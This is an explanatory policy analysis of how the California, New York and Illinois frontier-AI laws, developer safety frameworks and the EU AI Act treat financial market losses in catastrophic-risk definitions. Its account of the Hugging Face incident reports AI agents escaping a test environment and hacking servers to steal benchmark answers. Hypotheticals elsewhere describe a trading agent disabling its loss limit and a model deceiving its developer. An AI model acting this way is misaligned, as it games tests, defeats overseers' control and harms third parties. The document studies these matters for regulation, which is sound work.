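# Whether catastrophic-risk definitions for AI should count financial market harm

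## What a catastrophic-risk definition does

Some laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk that an AI model will contribute to harm above a set number of casualties or dollar amount. California enacted the first such state law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same definition. In all three states, a single incident crosses the threshold if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if property damage and property losses exceed $1 billion. Anyone who sets a dollar threshold must also decide which losses count towards it, and losses in financial markets are among the hardest to classify.

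Suppose an unsupervised AI model breaks into a news agency's account and publishes a false report that a large company is about to go bankrupt. By the afternoon, the company's shares have lost $1 billion in value, but nobody is injured and nothing is broken. The three state laws do not count this as a catastrophe, because each contains an equity exclusion, a clause under which a loss in the value of equity (company shares) is not damage to or loss of property. New York's version is one sentence long (New York State Senate, *Loss of equity*, 2026). But the same laws define property as "tangible or intangible", so a model that stole $1 billion in digital currency would probably meet the definition. The laws do not mention cases between these two, such as falling bond prices, trades that fail to complete, and businesses that lose income because a payment system is down.

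### What follows once a risk counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places duties on developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the developer looks for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, and uses outside assessors. These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally.

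If a catastrophic risk materializes, California gives the developer 15 days from discovery to report the incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allow 72 hours instead of 15 days. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Penalties reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

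Developers pay these penalties for failing to publish, failing to report, making misleading statements or departing from their own frameworks, not for the catastrophe itself. Only the state attorney general can sue to recover the money. Fortune (2026) reported a typical accusation from February 2026, in which a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a model that crossed the "high risk" cybersecurity line in its framework without the safeguards it prescribed for that level. The complaint did not depend on any harm having occurred.

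If a catastrophic-risk definition counted market losses, a developer would have to study in advance how its models might disrupt a market, and report if one did. It would not have to compensate investors, which lowers the stakes of counting those losses. Courts limit claims for purely financial loss for reasons that concern compensation, and those reasons apply only in part to a duty to plan and report.

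Adding financial loss to the California law's definition would raise two problems. First, the law's whistleblower clause protects employees who disclose a danger "to the public health or safety" resulting from a catastrophic risk. A model that could empty a stock exchange's accounts may pose no such danger, so the wider definition would not by itself protect an employee who warned of it, unless the developer had also broken the law in some other way. Second, California's reports go to an emergency-services office. Illinois's go to an emergency-management agency and the state attorney general. Neither emergency body supervises markets. New York placed its office inside the Department of Financial Services, which makes it a more natural recipient for reports of a market disruption.

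### Harm test and conduct test

An incident must meet both a harm test and a conduct test under the state definitions. The harm test sets the kind and amount of harm required, with thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The conduct test requires the model to have provided expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; engaged, without meaningful human oversight, in conduct that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

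The false bankruptcy report meets the conduct test, because the model broke into an account unsupervised, and fails only the harm test. An investment fund's staff might instead use a model to trade, watch it closely, and see it sell so fast that the market crashes. The losses may be a hundred times larger, but this case fails the conduct test because the model has not attacked anything, stolen anything or escaped anyone's control. Deleting the equity exclusion would therefore bring the false report under the definition but not the crash. A drafter who is mainly worried about such crashes has to change the conduct test, because rewording "property" would not cover them.

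### When the line is too narrow or too wide

California has already had an incident that its definition missed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, Mission Local reported, and a state emergency-services official told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and none of them triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to make it narrower than his earlier bill, which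 the governor vetoed, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

This episode is weak support for counting more kinds of loss. The agents' conduct looks like what the conduct test describes, but the harm seems to have been too small, and a longer list of countable losses would hardly have made it large enough. Governor Gavin Newsom's response also focused on conduct. His September order sought recommendations on extending incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An incident below the threshold can still lead to legal action. In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the same attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

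A broad definition also has drawbacks. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during development, while saying that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who heads a company that works on AI control systems, as saying that established firms can absorb such costs but newer ones may not. This objection is weaker while the heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it has still shaped the law. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments made to answer opponents raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed an audit requirement and narrowed several definitions.

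With market losses, the worse problem is that minor incidents could dilute the category. A company worth $2 trillion loses $1 billion in value when its shares fall by 0.05 per cent, which can happen within minutes on an ordinary day. If falls in share value counted in full, a minor break-in by a model at such a company could legally count as a catastrophe because of a price movement nobody would otherwise have noticed. An office that received such reports would soon have trouble picking out the serious ones.

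A definition that is too broad or too narrow may last. SB 53 requires a state department to review every year the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers covered, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk." Congress may reopen the matter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), no federal statute yet overrides the state laws, and the sponsors of the leading House bill are rewriting it so that more protective state rules would survive.

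### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A catastrophic-risk definition also affects the limits that developers set for their own models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), drew the distinction most later work uses, between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. US aviation rules, for instance, require that a failure preventing safe flight and landing have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs extra safety measures, such as being able to give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. The 10^26 operations in the state laws are a compute threshold, which the GovAI paper recommends only as a first filter.

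Risk thresholds deal directly with what society cares about, but they depend on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably for AI, because there are few past incidents to learn from. Developers can test capabilities with more confidence, so Koessler and her co-authors recommend using both. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then trace how a model could cause harm and work out which capabilities would push the risk over that limit. It would base day-to-day decisions mainly on those capabilities.

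The state definitions specify how severe a catastrophic risk must be, but on likelihood they require only that it be "foreseeable and material". Developers must then set their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk. If market losses counted, a developer would have to work out which capabilities could cause a billion-dollar loss, perhaps the ability to break into trading systems or forge company announcements, and test for them.

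Developers' practice still falls short of the GovAI recommendation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI's framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but does not assign probabilities to specific risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk.

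The GovAI paper says a rule needs a limit on which consequences count, because a general-purpose technology has a vast number of them. One possible limit it suggests is to count only harm that stems directly from the model. Under that limit, a theft from an exchange counts, but it is doubtful that a fall in prices does, because it happens through thousands of traders reacting to news. The paper also warns against neglecting a type of harm merely because it is hard to measure. It adds that a risk limit covering more scenarios should be looser. When US regulators merged three separate limits for rocket launches, of 30 in a million each, they set the combined limit at 100 in a million. By the same reasoning, adding market losses to an existing $1 billion threshold tightens the rule, so a drafter might want a separate, higher threshold for them.

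In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts, who generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold and that governments should be able to enforce it. The size of a share price movement is easy to verify because anyone can look up the prices, but it is much harder to verify why the price moved.

### Five kinds of loss

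Lawyers, insurers and economists divide up losses in different ways, but five kinds are enough for this subject.

| Kind of loss | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Bodily injury | A van runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. |
| Damage to tangible property | The van also crushes the bicycle. |
| Loss of intangible property | A thief guesses a password and empties someone's digital-currency wallet. |
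| Pure economic loss | Police close the street after the crash, and an undamaged café loses a day's takings. |
| Fall in market value | Shares in the van's manufacturer drop when news spreads that the brakes failed. |

The distinction between intangible property and market value causes the most confusion, because a share is intangible property with a market value. If a thief moves someone's shares into another account, the owner has lost property, whereas if the share price halves, the owner still has every share but they are worth less.

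A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Market capitalisation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. A company with 500 million shares at $40 is worth $20 billion, and a fall to $38 reduces that by $1 billion. For holders who have not sold, this is a paper loss, which disappears if the price recovers. Suppose one of them panics and sells at $38, and the next day the price is back at $40. The buyer has gained the $2 a share that the seller lost. Economists call this a transfer, because society has directly lost nothing. A real loss leaves society poorer, as when a payment system fails for a week and food rots because nobody can pay the hauliers.

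A fall in share value can reflect a real loss that is also counted elsewhere. If a fire destroys a $1 billion factory and the owner's market capitalisation drops by $1 billion, adding the two figures counts one loss twice. Pure economic loss can include transfers between businesses as well as real losses. When a café loses customers, for example, they may have eaten next door, in which case the neighbouring business gained what the café lost.

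### The drafter's decisions

Anyone writing or judging such a definition has roughly these decisions to make, in this order:

1. What the definition is for: planning, reporting, compensation, or some mixture.
2. Whether to start from the state laws' formula, and how to treat the losses that lie between intangible property and the equity exclusion.
3. Whether a broader term, such as the "economic damage" in OpenAI's framework, would serve better than "property".
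4. Whether to borrow the line that tort law draws between pure economic loss and loss that follows from injury or property damage.
5. Whether to treat correlated losses, which strike many parties at once from one cause, as a separate problem, as insurers do.
6. Which ways of disrupting a market the conduct test should reach.
7. How to measure the loss, what to do about paper losses and transfers, and how firmly to tie the loss to one model.
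8. Which words and which figure to use, and whether they give sensible answers on test cases.

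## What the California, New York and Illinois laws count

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the closely matching laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models in every state. Anything the California drafters left unclear in September 2025 is therefore also unclear in New York and Illinois, and will be in any other state that copies the text.

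### Reading the definition clause by clause

Under the definition, a risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. A model can materially contribute without being the only cause. If a model breaks into an exchange and a gang then empties the accounts, both have contributed. None of the three laws sets a minimum share, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. After a market crash, a developer could argue that thousands of other traders were responsible.

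The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are alternatives, and harms below one do not count toward the other. An incident with 40 serious injuries and $900 million of destroyed property meets neither. The laws set no date for valuing the property and have no rule for subtracting other people's gains or money that the victims later recover. Summaries often shorten the dollar threshold to "$1 billion in damage", as Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) and a synopsis for California legislators do. This omits the word "property", which determines how the laws treat market losses.

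The equity exclusion is in a different part of each law. California's is in section 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code and again in section 1107.2 of the Labor Code, which protects whistleblowers. New York's is in section 1423, and Illinois's is in section 25(c), among the civil penalties.

California's Labor Code chapter repeats the definition of catastrophic risk but not the definition of property as "tangible or intangible", so a court might have to decide whether intangible property counts there. It probably does, because shares are intangible and there would be no need to exclude them if property meant only physical objects.

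The harm must also arise from "a single incident". In the conduct test, the condition that the model acts without meaningful human oversight applies only to cyberattacks and the named crimes, not to help with weapons or to evading control. None of the laws defines "single incident", "cyberattack" or "equity".

Finally, the definition has three exceptions. A risk does not count if it comes from information already publicly accessible in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from the model's combination with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The last exception could matter in finance. A trading model sends orders through a broker's system and an exchange's matching engine, and trades against other firms' programs, so a developer could try to blame any of these for the harm.

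### How the wording changed

The definition derives from SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 set the threshold at $500 million, half the present figure, and also attached penalties to harm itself. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, a developer whose model caused death, bodily harm, or property damage or theft could have owed up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 per cent for later offences. What counted as property could therefore have determined whether a developer owed a large fine, whereas under SB 53 it mostly affects what developers must plan for and report.

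New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the bill's definition of "critical harm", and the California Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis of SB 53 gives the wording California was then considering. Both bills used the phrase "rights in money or property", but neither state kept it.

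| | New York's RAISE Act as first signed | California's SB 53 in July 2025 | The text now law in all three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
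| Cyberattacks | Only as a crime | Conducting one or assisting in one | Conducting one without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by the model | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |

The change from "rights in money or property" to "property" may not have narrowed the test much, because a right to receive money, such as a bank deposit or an unpaid invoice, is itself intangible property. The committee's September analysis still paraphrased the test as damage to "rights in money or property" after the amendment had replaced those words. That wording may only be left over from July, but if it was deliberate, the committee's staff thought the two phrases meant the same thing.

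Other changes probably matter more for financial harm. The July text covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted text omits "scheme" and "course of conduct". Suppose a model takes $200,000 from each of 6,000 brokerage accounts over two months, for a total of $1.2 billion. The July text would have covered this as a scheme. Under the enacted text, a developer could argue that there were 6,000 incidents, each far below the threshold. One model pursuing one plan should probably count as one incident, but the developer could cite the deletion as evidence against that reading.

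The treatment of cyberattacks also changed. The July text covered attacks that a model assisted, so it would have applied to criminals who used a model to break into a clearing house, the institution that stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades. The enacted text covers an attack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which criminals closely direct the model does not count, however much they steal.

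California also narrowed what developers must report. The July bill's list of "critical safety incidents" included any loss of control over a model that caused damage to rights in money or property, with no minimum amount. If a trading agent had escaped its developer's control and lost a client $5 million, the developer would have had to tell the state. The enacted list covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Financial harm now makes an incident reportable only if it meets the full definition of catastrophic risk, except where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. For someone who wants early warning of market trouble, this deletion may matter more than the equity exclusion, because a regulator learns more from reports of several $5 million failures than from waiting for a $1 billion one.

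New York's first version lasted about three months. When Hochul signed it, she objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In December, Mondaq expected the changes to be a revenue threshold, lower penalties and a new oversight office, but lawmakers repealed the whole article and replaced it with California's text, including the harm test and the equity exclusion. Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026) lists it as chapter 96 of that year's laws. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill modelled on the other two on 6 July, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs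 Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

### Who asked for the equity exclusion

The exclusion entered SB 53 late, in the version of 5 September 2025, after the Assembly's privacy committee had already passed the bill without it. The committee took the bill up again on 11 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The committee's staff warned at the time that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

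The Assembly committee lists the exclusion among thirteen sets of changes made "to address opposition concerns", but does not say which group was behind any of them or why equity was singled out. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology-industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended. Any of them might have asked for the exclusion, but no available source identifies who did or explains why.

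Most large developers either have listed shares or depend on companies that do, and they would not want the market's reaction to a minor incident to make it a catastrophe under the law. That is a plausible motive for the clause, but it is a guess based on the clause's effect, and the drafters may have had another.

The committee describes the clause in two ways in the same analysis. It first lists the clause among the exemptions that narrowed the bill, but later writes that the amendment "clarifies" that a loss of equity value does not count. If the clause is an exemption, a fall in value would otherwise have counted as damage to property, and falls in the value of other assets presumably still do. If it is a clarification, a fall in value was never damage to property, and the drafters mentioned equity only because it was the example that worried people.

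### Losses that the text leaves open

These two readings of the clause give different answers for assets other than shares. On the narrow reading, an owner suffers damage to or loss of property only when the property itself is gone or the rights that make it up no longer work. On the broad reading, a fall in market value is enough unless the asset is equity. The answers below are interpretations, since none of the three laws mentions these cases. They concern only the harm test and assume a loss of more than $1 billion.

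| Event | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A model steals cryptocurrency from an exchange | Counts | Counts |
| The cryptocurrency's price falls after the theft | Does not count | Counts |
| A model transfers money out of bank deposits | Counts | Counts |
| Depositors cannot reach their money for three days | Probably does not count | Unclear |
| The price of a company's bonds falls | Does not count | Counts |
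| The company defaults on its bonds because a model emptied its accounts | Counts, at least for the stolen money | Counts |
| Investors lose money on futures tied to share prices | Unclear | Probably counts |
| Shops lose sales while a payment system is down | Probably does not count | Probably does not count |

The narrow reading fits the words better. The main clause refers to loss "of" property, while the exclusion refers to loss "of value", so the drafters knew how to refer to value when they meant it. The broad reading still has some support. SB 53 directs courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes, and lawyers often infer from a specific exception that similar things outside it remain covered. But the purposes in the act's findings concern public safety, and the dangers named there are AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A court that construed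 the act liberally to serve those purposes would have little reason to add bond prices.

For bonds, the choice of reading can decide whether an incident meets the threshold. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, so its holder is a creditor and not an owner of the company. Suppose a model's attack on a utility causes the utility's shares to lose $2 billion in value and its bonds to lose $1.1 billion. The share losses plainly don't count. On the broad reading, the bond losses alone put the incident over the threshold, although both prices fell for the same reason and both may recover within days. It is hard to think of a policy reason for that result. Some securities are even harder to classify, such as convertible bonds, which the holder may exchange for shares.

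Deposits are simpler to classify if someone takes the money. A deposit is a debt that a bank owes its customer, so if a model sends $1 billion elsewhere, either the customer or the bank loses money. Which of them bears the loss matters little, because the definition does not require the property to belong to any particular person. A bank run is harder to classify, because customers who withdraw their savings after a false rumour have lost nothing, and the shareholders' losses fall under the exclusion. Depositors lose property only if the bank then fails and cannot repay everyone.

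The exclusion for lost equity value gives odd results with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Suppose two funds each lose $10 million when share prices fall by 10 per cent. The first owns shares that are now worth less, so it has lost equity value. The second holds futures, which are contracts to buy at a fixed price on a later date, and has had to pay out $10 million in cash as the price fell. A literal reader could say that the second fund lost cash rather than equity, so its loss counts. But the other party to the contract received the same amount, and none of the laws has a rule for setting that gain against the loss. A sensible court would probably treat the second fund's loss as an indirect loss of equity value, though the text does not require it to.

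The laws do not define "equity", so it is unclear whether some crypto assets count. A coin that works only as money is not equity, while a digital token that represents a company share almost certainly is. A token that gives its holder votes and a portion of a project's fees could be classified either way, as could interests in partnerships and investment funds. A developer has to guess, and that guess may determine whether it counts a billion-dollar fall in a token's price as a catastrophe.

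Lost profits have the weakest claim to count as damage to or loss of property. A shop that cannot take card payments for a day because of an attack still owns everything it owned before, and income it hoped to earn is not ordinarily property. If the attack also corrupts the shop's records, the cost of restoring them looks like damage to intangible property, but the laws do not settle whether the lost income would then count too. Failed trades are also uncertain. A buyer who has paid for securities and not received them has arguably lost property for as long as the failure lasts, but it would be strange to value a two-day delay at the full price of the securities.

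California and New York both exempt statements about catastrophic risk that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that adopts the narrow reading in its safety framework and explains it openly is therefore unlikely to face a penalty for misleading the public for that reason alone. The uncertainty is harder to manage after an incident, when the developer has days to decide whether a loss of, say, $1.3 billion in mixed assets must be reported.

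### Whether market manipulation meets the conduct test

Market manipulation means distorting a price on purpose, for example by spreading false news or by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can trade against them (spoofing). US federal law treats manipulation as an offence in its own right, but the conduct test does not list it or securities fraud more generally. A model that manipulates a market therefore meets the test only if it also does something the test lists. What follows is again interpretation.

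Theft by false pretense comes closest to covering market manipulation. Suppose an unsupervised model buys shares in a small mining company, posts invented drilling results, and sells once the price has risen. In California, theft by false pretense generally requires the thief to deceive an owner into handing over property. A prosecutor could argue that the model did this to the buyers, who paid because of its lie. A defence lawyer would answer that the buyers dealt with an anonymous market, received real shares, and in many cases never saw the posts. Spoofing fits the crime less well, because the only false statement is the one implied by the order.

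If the scheme counts as theft, the harm test becomes easier to meet in one respect, because the buyers' loss is then the money they paid, which is property, and not merely the value of their shares. But the relevant amount would be what the model took from them. A scheme that earned $30 million while reducing a company's market capitalisation by $4 billion would still fall well short of $1 billion.

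A model might instead meet the test by breaking into an account or computer system. A forged announcement posted from a hacked account involves a cyberattack, but the same announcement posted from a new account the model opened itself probably does not. A model that floods an exchange with valid orders to slow it down is a less clear case. The exchange may be disrupted as much as it would be in an ordinary denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker overloads a computer with requests, but the model has used the system as any customer could. A model that threatens to do this unless somebody pays is committing extortion, but its conduct then qualifies because of the threat and the ransom, not the disturbance to prices.

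Evading control is the broadest way for financial harm to count under these laws, and perhaps the most relevant to accidents. It requires no crime. If a bank limits how much its trading agent may lose, and the agent disables the limit and keeps selling, it has arguably evaded its user's control. The bank's lost cash would then count as property on most views. An agent that trades badly within its limits has not evaded control. An agent that finds a permitted but unexpected way around a limit falls between these cases, and the laws do not specify how serious an evasion has to be.

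Some large market disruptions would involve none of this conduct. The Assembly committee warned in its September analysis of the bill that widespread use of a few frontier models could leave sectors such as finance open to "systemic failures" if a model had flaws, bugs or biases. If forty banks used the same model under proper supervision, and a flaw in it made them all sell on the same morning, the crash would not meet the conduct test, so the bill would not cover it.

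New York's first version came closer to covering market manipulation than anything now in force. It counted conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, including soliciting or aiding such a crime, according to a second Mondaq article on the act. Manipulation is a crime of intent, so a model that manipulated a market with little or no human intervention would have met the conduct test, and its victims' losses could have counted as damage to "rights in money or property". Neither Mondaq article mentions an equity exclusion in that version. California's July draft probably would not have covered manipulation, because its phrase "serious or violent felony" is a California term for a list of offences such as murder, robbery and arson.

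### Who can change the definition

California's yearly review does not change the harm test, and earlier proposals for updating the state's AI definitions were not designed to revisit the kinds of loss that count either. In 2024, amendments proposed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* would have let a state body update the definition of a "covered model". Early drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. According to a transcript published by CalMatters, Senator Wiener told a hearing that the attorney general would lose that power and that the Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the Legislature.

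New York and Illinois have given their agencies a wider brief than California has. From 1 January 2028, New York's oversight office must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, with any "recommended updates to this article", which can include changes to the harm test and the equity exclusion. The Illinois General Assembly requires the state's emergency-management agency to produce a similar report by 1 January 2029, in consultation with the attorney general. New York's office is better placed to notice a problem with market losses because it is part of the state's financial regulator.

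New York's office can also make rules to implement the act. It could reasonably use that power to explain what "equity" means or whether a frozen deposit counts as lost, but it could not plausibly use it to repeal section 1423. The act also allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. That might let it collect information on financial incidents below the threshold without changing the definition, although a developer could challenge such a rule as going beyond the act's purpose.

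So far the office, known as DIGIT, has dealt with more basic matters. By late November 2026 it had opened a registration portal and told developers to file their quarterly risk summaries within 30 days of each quarter's end, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new state centre at Binghamton University will help it review developers' safety frameworks, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Those frameworks may give the office its first evidence of how companies interpret the word "property". Hochul is considering adding a requirement for emergency shutdown mechanisms, which would change developers' duties but not which losses count.

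Federal law could affect the definition indirectly. All three states let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter, and that standard might define reportable harm differently. New York's January 2028 report is the first scheduled opportunity for an official recommendation on the equity exclusion, though Congress could override the state laws or a state legislature could act before then.

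## What company policies, European rules and other definitions count

Several definitions use terms other than "property". OpenAI's main safety policy refers to economic damage, a survey of 272 experts used financial loss, and the European Union's AI Act covers disruption of critical infrastructure. Some of these definitions would cover losses that the three state laws leave out. Others cover less than their wording suggests, because the company or regulator applies them through a list of dangers that does not include finance.

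### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI has one definition for complying with the law and another for its own decisions. The first is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. That definition includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to "$1 billion of property damages or losses", in a single incident.

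This is nearly the California formula, but the word order could matter. The statute counts a loss only if it is a loss of property. OpenAI's phrase could be read to cover losses of any kind, including a billion dollars of missed sales during a payment outage. OpenAI probably did not intend a wider test. The same document uses "systemic risk" to include catastrophic risks under the California law, so that law's equity exclusion would apply to them.

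The document's four risk categories probably matter more in practice than this wording. They are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A market disruption could fall under cyber offence if a model helped someone attack an exchange, or under loss of control if a model stole or extorted money on its own. A campaign of false rumours about a bank is harder to classify. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, which fits such a campaign, but its examples all concern elections, public opinion and democratic processes. It also calls its work on manipulation exploratory and does not yet estimate the severity and probability of harm from it, though it does for the other three categories. Staff using this document would have little reason to study how a model might start a bank run.

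OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The economic figure first appeared in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, alongside the severe harm or death of "many individuals". In 2025 OpenAI changed "many individuals" to "thousands" and kept the economic figure.

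"Economic damage" is wider than "property", and OpenAI does not explain the term in its definition. Output lost while a payment network is down would count in any ordinary sense of the phrase. Falls in share prices are less clear. On an unremarkable day, a stock market worth $60 trillion can fall by half a per cent, which is a paper loss of $300 billion for shareholders. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get the most attention. Counting paper losses would defeat that purpose, so the better reading is that they don't count, or at least not in full.

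The dollar figure also affects actual decisions only indirectly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The test includes no dollar amount. A definition of severe harm matters earlier, when a company chooses which capabilities to track.

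OpenAI may change this wording. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced in August that it was rewriting the policy, which it thought no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, it was still applying the policy to Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, is mainly about containing and monitoring models rather than about which harms are severe. The phrase "hundreds of billions" is worth checking against the latest version of the policy before citing it.

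### Other developers

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, if a model directly caused them. The requirement of direct causation would make it hard to count a fall in market prices.

Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version that took effect on 8 July is organised around recommendations for the industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports. The policy's published version history (Anthropic, 2026) describes capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, but mentions none for finance. The risk reports are supposed to quantify risk across all the company's deployed models, so Anthropic could in principle include market disruption in them without setting a new threshold.

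Google DeepMind's framework, as of September 2025, is also based on capabilities. It refers to harm at "severe scale" but gives no dollar figure.

Meta's framework of February 2025 came closer to covering financial harm. It listed widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations through large-scale fraud and scams among its catastrophic outcomes. It set no minimum loss and did not require damage to property. A model that persuaded thousands of investors to buy worthless shares would fit this description more easily than the state laws, under which a prosecutor would have to show that the scheme was theft. But Meta tied the outcome to fraud, so a crash caused by a badly designed trading model would not have counted.

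### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act sets no dollar or euro threshold for catastrophe. Its term "systemic risk" covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affect the "Union market", because the models reach many users or because they have negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The "Union market" is the EU's single market for goods and services, so the term does not refer to share prices. A financial crisis could still qualify as a negative effect on society as a whole.

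The Act's definition of a "serious incident" is more specific. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, compare it with California's law. The Act lists four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
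- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough for an incident to count as serious, but the other categories depend on what "serious" means. Gomez and her co-authors point out that these categories apply however the harm arose. The Act therefore has no equivalent of California's conduct test. California's law would not cover a crash set off by forty supervised banks all using the same flawed model, but the crash could be a serious incident in Europe if it caused one of the listed harms.

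That would depend on two of the categories. On property, the Act leaves the same doubt as the state laws because it does not define the term, and it does not partly settle that doubt by excluding equity, as they do. A regulator could easily treat emptied accounts as serious harm to property. To treat lower share prices that way, it would have to decide that a loss of value is harm to the property itself.

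Financial market harm is more likely to count as a disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from an EU directive whose sectors include banking and financial market infrastructure, such as trading venues and clearing houses. An attack that stopped a clearing house from working would therefore disrupt critical infrastructure, but the disruption must also be "irreversible". If the clearing house reopened two days later, the disruption would be serious but not obviously irreversible, even if firms went bankrupt in the meantime.

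Gomez and colleagues propose a fuller test of whether harm is reversible, which asks in turn whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state, and restore the state of society, including institutional trust and market structure. They note that financial regulators usually ask whether a bank can restore its systems, not whether anyone has corrected the resulting distortions in the market. Under their test, a two-day failure that permanently drove investors away could count as partly irreversible. The Act's wording supports the opposite conclusion, because it refers to irreversible disruption of the infrastructure's "management or operation", and both would be back to normal after two days.

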